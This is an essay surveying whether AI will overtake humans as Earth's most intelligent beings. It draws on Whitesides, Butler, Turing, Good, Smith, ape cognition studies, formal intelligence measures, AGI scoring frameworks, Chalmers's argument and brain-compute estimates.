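# Whether AI will overtake humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth, and what would follow

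## The assumption that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth

Almost everyone believes that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth, though people rarely need to say so. Other animals run faster or see better, but in recorded history no other creature has written a law or designed a bridge, and people have built their institutions on the expectation that none will. Research in artificial intelligence (AI), which builds machines to do things that require thought in humans, has called this belief into question, and some writers now hold that it is already false.

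In *Assumptions*, an essay on the future of chemistry, George Whitesides (2004) of Harvard chose the belief that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth as his first example of an idea that science might overturn. He was not an expert in computing and did not claim to be, but he offered a way to decide which beliefs are worth watching.

### Working backward from what people take for granted

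Scientists love to predict the future of science, and they are nearly always wrong. Ordinary research, which improves on what is already known, is fairly predictable. But Whitesides thought forecasts go wrong because the discoveries that remake societies tend to be surprises, and even their discoverers cannot see what will come of them. Nobody who saw the first nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum of ethanol, a readout of how the molecule's atoms respond in a magnetic field, could have guessed that the technique would one day let people watch a brain at work. Whitesides expected forecasts that start from present science to fail, because the forecaster has to guess both what science will find and what society will do with it.

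So he reversed the approach. He first asked what a society takes for granted, because a change there would matter most, and then whether any imaginable science could make it untrue. He used "assumption" to mean an idea so settled that it limits what people can imagine. He called an assumption vulnerable if plausible science could make it false, and he thought it very likely that this would eventually happen to any such assumption.

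His past cases are easy to follow because the assumptions in them no longer hold. Frederick the Great and Sun Tzu would both have denied that anyone could ever destroy a city on the far side of the globe at a single stroke. Then quantum mechanics led to nuclear weapons, and engineers put them on intercontinental missiles. Birth control similarly overturned assumptions about the relation between women and society. Both changes are now ordinary facts of life, which makes the failed assumptions much easier to recognise than they were beforehand.

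In both cases the old limit was a lack of means, not a law of nature. Most of the beliefs that Whitesides expected to survive come from physics, such as that nothing will travel faster than light in a vacuum and that the second law of thermodynamics will still hold. But he also listed mind reading as impossible, though no physical law forbids it and the same essay describes research on devices that would turn thought directly into mechanical motion. His list of nine vulnerable assumptions, which includes human mortality and the supremacy of the nation state, was by his own account entirely personal. He conceded that reasoning backward may be as fallible as reasoning forward, but claimed that reasoning backward has the advantage of directing attention to large social questions and perhaps giving earlier warning of them.

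### "Only Living Creatures Think; We Think Best"

The title of the second assumption on Whitesides's list combines two claims, that machines cannot think and that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth. A machine that could think, but poorly, would refute only the first, while a species of ape more intelligent than humans would refute only the second.

He first considered whether another species could rival human intelligence and thought it improbable. Complex animals need years or decades to produce a generation, new variants arise slowly by mutation, and evolution took a very long time to bring humans to their present position. People would also probably not be kind to a species that showed signs of catching up. None of these obstacles applies to computers. They run through their cycles much faster than chemical signals cross the gaps between nerve cells, and they can be reprogrammed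 far faster than selection changes a species. People also improve them on purpose. He guessed that perhaps hundreds of thousands of creative people were already working on better components for the World Wide Web, on faster communication between them, and on systems that would work with little or no human supervision.

This argument compares rates, so it cannot show that a fast-improving system will reach human intelligence. The system may stop short if intelligence needs an ingredient that the improvement never supplies. Whitesides recognized this and made the answer depend on whether intelligence is an oddity of highly evolved organisms or something that arises, or that engineers can produce, in any sufficiently complex information-processing system. He leaned toward the latter. As far as he could tell, the human brain was special only in its complexity, the density of its connections and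 its ability to modify itself through experience, though he could not rule out that self-consciousness involves some subtle quantum effect.

He concluded that he did not know whether science would produce intelligent machines, and did not know that it was impossible. That is a decent reason to keep watch, but it is much weaker than the very high probability he attached to vulnerable assumptions in general, and he never reconciled the two.

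He was wrong, or at least early, to look for machine intelligence in the web as a whole. Single computers seemed too simple to him, but he thought the web might grow complex enough to start thinking without anyone intending it. Companies set out to build the systems that have since put the assumption in doubt, and trained them for ability. That fits his point about deliberate improvement much better than his idea that a mind might arise by accident in a network.

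Whitesides's questions have held up better than the web hypothesis. He asked in a parenthesis what would count as intelligence in a machine, but did not answer. He also asked whether intelligence brings self-awareness with it or the two are different in kind. He thought a porpoise or a chimpanzee was probably self-aware and a human fetus certainly was not, so on his view being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-awareness. Finally, he asked whether people would notice a self-aware network, and suspected that they would not, at least for a long time. Humans are bad at imagining existences unlike their own, and a mind spread over crystals and optical fibre would have just as much trouble imagining a life of water, food and sex.

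A machine peer is an artificial system whose general intellectual ability equals or exceeds that of humans. Whitesides called it a "peer competitor" and then added "peer partner" in brackets, remarking that our species has never been good at sharing. Whether it competed or cooperated with us, humans would no longer have sole possession of first place in intelligence. Whitesides also allowed that humans and machines might never compete, because if people learn to connect brains and computers closely enough, "animal" and "machine" may no longer refer to separate things.

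### Earlier doubts

Doubt about this assumption is much older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". The letter treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its common ancestor and large steamships as its most advanced forms. Butler argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals, but faster. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" as masters of the earth, and later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

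Butler wrote that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought people would probably live better than before, since the machines would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction and would have every reason to treat them kindly. But he then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people could not do this, their servitude had already begun.

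The letter is a satire, so it is hard to attribute a position to it. But it uses steam engines as evidence for the same comparison of rates that Whitesides made 141 years later. This is a reason to be a little wary of the comparison, because machines were improving faster than animals in 1863 even though nobody was close to building one that could think.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered an objection to thinking machines that he named "Heads in the Sand", which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He observed that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most who consider the matter. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He declined to refute the objection and suggested that consolation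 would be more appropriate.

Turing was right that an outcome's being dreadful is no evidence that it is impossible. But a comforting belief can also be correct, so showing that people hold the assumption because it comforts them does not show that it is false. In the same paper, Turing made a forecast about the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. A machine could do this by passing for an ordinary person, so the forecast did not require machines to surpass humans.

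He went further in a BBC talk in 1951. He said that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us, but that no one worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought that thinking machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Humans would then feel greatly humbled as a species, he said, and later writers have compared this prospect to the humbling effect of Copernicus's and Darwin's discoveries.

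In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that machines would go past the human level once they reached it, and most later discussion starts from his argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. Its successor could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

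Good's argument begins with a machine that is, by definition, already far more intelligent than any human, and derives what happens next. It leaves open how anyone would build that machine. Good gave a partial answer in reply to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he gave no calculation.

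Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates the process with AlphaGo Zero, a system DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned without human games by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. The comparison is partial because AlphaGo Zero improved at Go using a training method fixed by its designers, whereas Good's machine would also improve the method.

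Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His predictions about its design were more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a high command of language, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, though he also imagined its parts communicating by miniature radio. He was unsure whether the machine would benefit humanity. He opens his paper by stating that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later, he values it at a million times one economist's estimate of John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but says the sign of the figure is uncertain because the human race might instead become redundant.

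### The claim that the assumption has already failed

In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that humans are no longer, or soon will not be, the most intelligent beings on the planet "in any meaningful functional sense". He expected this to happen within a couple of years at most, whereas Whitesides had said only that he could not rule it out.

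The systems behind the claim are mostly large language models, the software used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers train it first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, it answers a question and stops. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and acting on the results. Smith describes it more simply as a program that keeps applying AI until the task is complete. Researchers score and compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

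As evidence, Smith cited AI systems that had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved difficult open problems in mathematics on their own and earned top grades in graduate courses. AI systems were also improving fast on a measure kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. The measure is how long the software tasks that an AI system can complete would take a human. Agents were taking over much of software engineering, though human engineers still checked the code. Smith granted that people remained better at some things, and that AI systems lacked long-term memory and could not learn on the fly. He expected both weaknesses to disappear because the world was about to spend so much money and computing power on them.

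Smith answered the complaint that machines do not really think by saying that a submarine has no fins to paddle and still outruns any fish. This is a fair reply if the question is what a system can do, but it does not address self-awareness, which Whitesides had kept separate. Smith also said that people keep rabbits and avoid keeping tigers because a pet should be weaker than its owner, and that from now on we will all be sleeping next to a tiger. This comparison goes further than his evidence because it treats intelligence as a kind of strength, which olympiad medals cannot establish.

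Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AGI has arrived. Others disagree, partly because definitions of AGI differ. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, which is close to what Good called ultraintelligence.

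Smith uses the word more freely. In another essay, which Asia Times republished, he declares that superintelligence is already here and complains that people keep changing the standard for it. A hundred years ago, he writes, people would probably have counted fast calculation and a large memory as part of intelligence. After computers surpassed everyone at both, people began to reserve the word "intelligence" for whatever machines still could not do. He concedes that they had a reason, since the early machines were powerful but very narrow.

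The same concession matters for Smith's own list. He points out that most people cannot do any of the things on it, but this compares a machine with a typical person on tasks at which the machine is strong. Good had asked for a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A system that wins olympiad medals but cannot remember last week's conversation meets Smith's standard and falls well short of Good's.

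## What "most intelligent" means and how to compare people with machines

Smith and Good measured machines against different people. Before asking whether humans or machines are ahead, it helps to know what people mean when they call humans the most intelligent. The easiest way to see this is to compare humans with our nearest relatives.

### What the human claim rests on

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes, and the obvious explanation for our lead is that the extra tissue makes us better at every kind of thinking. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this against the idea that humans have a special talent for learning from one another. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from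 school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities is larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

The children's lead was much larger on the social tasks than on the physical ones, although it should have been similar on both if humans simply had more general intelligence. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of trials right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children got 74 per cent right, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The widest gap came when the subjects watched someone solve a simple but unobvious problem and then tried it themselves. The children succeeded in 86 per cent of their attempts and the chimpanzees in 10 per cent. Chimpanzees were far better than the children at using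 a stick to pull in a reward that was out of reach (74 per cent against 23).

The percentages mean little on their own, because guessing would earn a fair score on some tasks and nothing on others. The split is also less clean than it looks from the averages, since children beat both kinds of ape on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, which may have disadvantaged the apes, although earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species.

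The best-known case of an ape beating people comes from Kyoto University, where Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed chimpanzees and students five numerals on a touchscreen. White squares then replaced the numerals, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, the students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both scored about 80 per cent when they had 650 milliseconds to look. At 210 milliseconds, too short for a human eye to scan the screen, the students fell to 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80.

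But Ayumu had practised over many sessions, while the students had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people were allowed to practise, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Two people is a tiny sample, but enough to refute the claim that humans cannot match it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) cites a later experiment in which trained humans got 90 per cent right.

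They also doubt that the task measures working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind while using them, because Inoue and Matsuzawa varied how long the numerals were visible but not how long the subject had to remember them. From a wide range of other experiments, Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold one to three items in working memory, compared with five to nine for adult humans. Some of their evidence comes from the wild. At Bossou in Guinea, a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to crack a nut with a loose stone anvil and a stone hammer, although they see others do it every day. In the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, chimpanzees use exposed tree roots as fixed anvils, so they have one fewer object to keep in mind, and all of them learn. This evidence about working memory is indirect, but it fits the laboratory results.

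So adult humans probably have more working memory than apes, and they certainly know and can do far more. But children of two and a half lack much of that advantage, and they acquire it from other people.

### One person, the best expert, or everyone together

Cumulative culture is the process in which people learn what earlier generations worked out, add to it and pass on the result. Apes pass on some habits too, but Herrmann and colleagues argue that ape thinking does not depend on culture as human thinking does. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the mental skills we regard as distinctively human. The laws and bridges that people offer as proof of human intelligence are products of cumulative culture. Even a very clever engineer would make little progress on a bridge without inherited mathematics and a steelworks.

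This makes "humans are the most intelligent" ambiguous. The claim can be about one ordinary adult, the best expert in each field, or collective human ability, which is what people achieve together through language, records, tools and institutions. Whether machines are more intelligent than humans depends on which of these we compare them with.

Current systems already outperform an ordinary adult at much written and mathematical work, as Smith's list shows, but do worse at things such as remembering what happened last week. The best human expert is a harder standard to meet. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, rates leading models below human experts at novel research and at running a company, though the first rating is already doubtful in mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems that experts could not. This standard is also a little unfair, because no person is the best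 expert in every field. A system that ranked second to the top specialist in every field would never meet it, even though the system would know more than any person who has ever lived.

Collective human ability is the hardest standard, and it matters most to the assumption as people have historically held it, because achievements such as the Moon landing took many people working together. A machine could outperform every individual alive and still fall well short of what a few thousand scientists, with their laboratories and suppliers, can do in a decade. It is also hard to separate human ability from machine ability. Language models learned from the written record of human culture, so a model that beats a person at general knowledge does so partly through other people's work. Scientists also now use AI, so collective human ability includes what machines contribute.

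It is also unclear what counts as "the machine". It may be one model answering from memory, a model with a search engine and a calculator, or thousands of copies working on a problem together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and say the humans in the comparison should at least get the same tools.

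### Definitions that do not start from humans

One way out is to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter treated it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments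 more weight, halving the weight with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of the weighted rewards.

In principle, this would put animals, people and machines on the same scale, but no general procedure can compute $K$, so researchers can only approximate the score.

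A worse difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, a particular universal computer for the programs to run on. Switching from one reference machine to another provably changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But if that number is 100, some weights may change by a factor of $2^{100}$, and anyone can design a reference machine on which a bizarre environment has a very short program. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close as you like to the maximum.

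A sensible person would not pick such a machine, but nobody has found a rule that singles out the sensible machines. I think of this as a problem about weights.

 Success in many environments only becomes one number when someone decides how much each environment counts, and every measure below faces the same decision.

François Chollet, then at Google, objected to using performance scores to measure intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, summarises the argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system scores well if it masters tasks very different from those it has met before, without needing a great deal of built-in knowledge or practice. AlphaGo Zero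 played millions of games against itself to become strong at Go. A human professional needs a tiny fraction of that practice, and so scores higher on Chollet's measure even while losing every game. The complaint about Ayumu's practice sessions rests on the same idea.

Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people acquire early, such as counting and the idea of an object. This keeps the comparison fair but makes humans the reference point again.

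Whether efficiency is the right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. An accountant who loses a job to software will not care how many examples the software needed to learn the work. But efficiency matters a great deal when there are no examples to learn from, as in a new kind of war or an unfamiliar disease.

### Scoring machines against an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the classification behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by analysing which test results are correlated. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The scores below are for two OpenAI models.

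| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for memory storage, which means that neither could learn something new and keep it. This is part of an uneven profile, with ability far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, but the table doesn't show the abilities above human level. The mathematics tests stop at calculus, so a system that can win an olympiad gets the same 10 points as one that can pass a good school examination. The score can therefore show that a machine has caught up with an educated adult, but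 not how far it has surpassed one. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude collective human ability because they want to measure an individual mind.

GPT-5 is well behind current models, so its score of 57 is out of date. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of settling claims about AGI, concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail this standard because it requires them to match humans across the whole profile of abilities. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether answering when prompted is enough.

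Whether a total of 57 per cent looks like more than half of human ability depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90, because it lets strength in some domains make up for weakness in others. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is 0, because a single score of 0 makes the whole product 0.

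Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers both cases and everything between them:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $p$ sets how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at $p = 1$, the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses the most of the three, at $p = -1$. Fourati averages the result over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to 1. GPT-5 scores 58 at $p = 1$ (one point above the published total), 16 at the geometric mean and almost 0 at $p = -1$, for an overall score of 24. GPT-4 scores 7 overall.

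GPT-5 has a zero in its profile, so its geometric mean ought to be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. With that floor, the imaginary system with nine perfect scores has a geometric mean of 25 and an overall score of about 38. If the floor were a millionth of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would drop from 16 to about 4 without any change in GPT-5 itself. The figure of 24 is best read as a sign that the profile is badly unbalanced, since its exact value depends partly on an arbitrary floor.

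Fourati argues for penalising imbalance because mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so the weakest can hold back the rest. The argument has some merit, but the case of Henry Molaison complicates it. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. His measured IQ remained normal, and few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. Neither kind of mean shows very well that someone with a near-zero score in one domain can be intelligent yet unable to live alone.

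Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's puzzles, where two variants of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. That agreement is now weaker evidence, because later models have scored far higher and a model can improve at such puzzles without being able to remember anything the next day. Fourati's rescoring of newer models used 17 benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so it does not update the figure of 24.

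Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell wrote with Legg and others, divides cognition into ten faculties and does not combine them into a total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The framework leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, because speed depends partly on hardware.

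Burnell and colleagues propose testing each faculty with many tasks, kept private so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This produces a profile showing what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. A system above the median in all ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample in each one, and a system at the 99th percentile in all ten does at least as well as almost everyone in the sample. But the sample is unlikely to include the best physicist alive, for example, and Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample will include the full range of human ability.

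This design is better than its predecessors because it tests people instead of assuming what they can do, and because scores can go beyond the level of an educated adult. But it is still only a design, and the published profiles describe imaginary systems. Good tests are also scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, which include some of the abilities where machines have looked weakest.

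### The objection that intelligence is not one scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking. Kelly noted that science has no intelligence ranking for animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator is exceptionally good at arithmetic. Kelly expected machines to exceed us in many kinds of thinking, but predicted that no single machine would outperform us at everything we do.

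Some evidence supports a common scale within a group. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in their scores. Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis on 19 AI models and found that one factor explained 90 per cent of the variation in their scores on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64 per cent among models released from September 2024, when systems specialised for reasoning arrived, but that group contained only four models. The high figures are partly an artefact, because newer models are better at nearly everything and developers train them on much the same text.

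Even a strong common factor would not answer Kelly, because it describes differences within a group. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, but this does not settle whether a giraffe is bigger than a hippopotamus. Comparing minds with different profiles requires deciding how much weight to give each ability, the problem Legg and Hutter ran into with their reference machine. The choice of weights stops mattering only when one mind leads in every ability. Good's ultraintelligent machine would meet that condition, but no existing system does.

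The objection applies equally to the assumption that humans are the most intelligent beings now. If no scale exists on which a machine could be smarter than humans, then none exists on which humans are smarter than squirrels, and no species has ever been the most intelligent. Kelly might accept that, but when most people call humans the most intelligent, they mean roughly that humans lead in the abilities that let a species do science, build things and plan far ahead. They give little weight to skills such as remembering where acorns are buried.

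A machine could overtake us in that sense without being better at everything. Kelly points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, but machines still took over most heavy labour. Kelly also argues that a mind, like any engineered thing, has to trade one strength against another. These trade-offs are tightest when size and energy are fixed, as they nearly are for a brain inside a skull. A developer, however, can make a model larger or connect it to specialised programs for tasks it does badly.

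## Whether intelligence can be engineered

Making a model larger helps only if a machine can have the abilities that people count as intelligence. Whitesides doubted that these abilities are limited to evolved organisms, but did not argue the point at length. Philosophers have developed the argument in more detail, and in 2026 a dispute began over whether engineers have already built a machine that has them.

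### The argument from the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid out the case as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. In condensed form, they are:

1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that obey physical laws and affect one another in lawful ways.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to get roughly the same behaviour.
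3. An emulation that behaves as a person does has human-level intelligence.
4. Humans are not at the ceiling of intelligence, and at least one way of building intelligent machines will leave room for improvement.

If all four are true, machines will reach the human level and then pass it, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this.

Every other organ of the body is a machine in the sense of the first premise. The brain would be an exception only if something non-physical intervened in it and changed what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence for such intervention.

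The second premise requires only an accurate enough model of the brain's parts, not a theory of thought. Such a model would still be very hard to build. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) points to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped the connections between them by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another. The failure to simulate the worm gives us good reason to doubt that anyone will emulate a human brain soon, but little reason to think it impossible.

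Engineers may not need to copy the brain. Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Anyone who can ask how likely its success was lives on a planet where it succeeded, so our existence can't show whether that success was nearly inevitable or a freak accident. The argument does show that blind variation and selection can produce intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

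Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the method used to create the intelligence. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but parents cannot refine the process to get steadily cleverer children. Emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. To reject the premise, one could claim that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or that humans are capable of building an equal but nothing more intelligent. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible. Skull size and food supply limited the human brain but do not limit a data centre.

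### Comparing a brain with a chip

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts about how powerful a computer would have to be to match a brain, if a computer can do so at all. He did this work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and measured computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

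Carlsmith's main method is to count signals. A brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Suppose each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and the high ones $10^{17}$. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than $10^{21}$ below 10 per cent.

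The higher figure is close to a physical limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, and he asked readers to treat all his numbers as tentative. Neuroscientists still know little about how the brain processes information, and their methods may be inadequate for finding out. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor that engineers understand completely, they found interesting patterns but could not determine how the chip worked.

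Even so, hardware fast enough to run a human-level system probably exists. In 2020, a chip costing about \$10,000 performed $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about \$1 billion, performed $4 \times 10^{17}$. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. A computer also needs enough memory and must move data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Most importantly, it needs the right software, which in machine learning has to be trained, and training can take far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about $10^{10}$ operations to label a picture but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. So a chip that could run a human-level system may be cheap long before anyone can afford to train the system.

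Chips are much faster than neurons. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. Speed is different from intelligence, a distinction Chalmers also makes, but a machine that thought as well as a good chemist and a hundred times faster would do a century's worth of the chemist's thinking in a year.

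Copying may matter even more. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. But a trained network is a file, so its owner can run as many identical copies as the available chips allow, each with everything the original learned.

The brain may be more energy-efficient than current chips, depending on which of Carlsmith's figures is right. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If matching the brain takes $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, it takes a hundred such chips and 3,500 times the brain's power. If $10^{13}$ is enough, a hundredth of one chip would do, at 7 watts, and the brain would be less efficient. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* proposed that a fair contest would give both sides the same energy and space, and likened judging present systems against humans to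 comparing a fired cannonball with a bird in flight. Such a contest is a reasonable way to compare efficiency, but the electricity for one H100 costs only a few dollars a day, which wouldn't prevent AI from overtaking humans.

### Objections from logic and mathematics

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. He also showed how to construct such a statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer that proves theorems follows formal rules, so there is a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, and so is not equivalent to that computer or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded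 that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

Gödel's proof shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the computer can prove that too. To know that the sentence itself is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this for a system as complicated as human mathematical reasoning. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Turing remarked in 1950 that people assert without proof that the human intellect is free of such limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness results to language models, accepts that those results also hold for human reasoning if we model it as a finite formal system.

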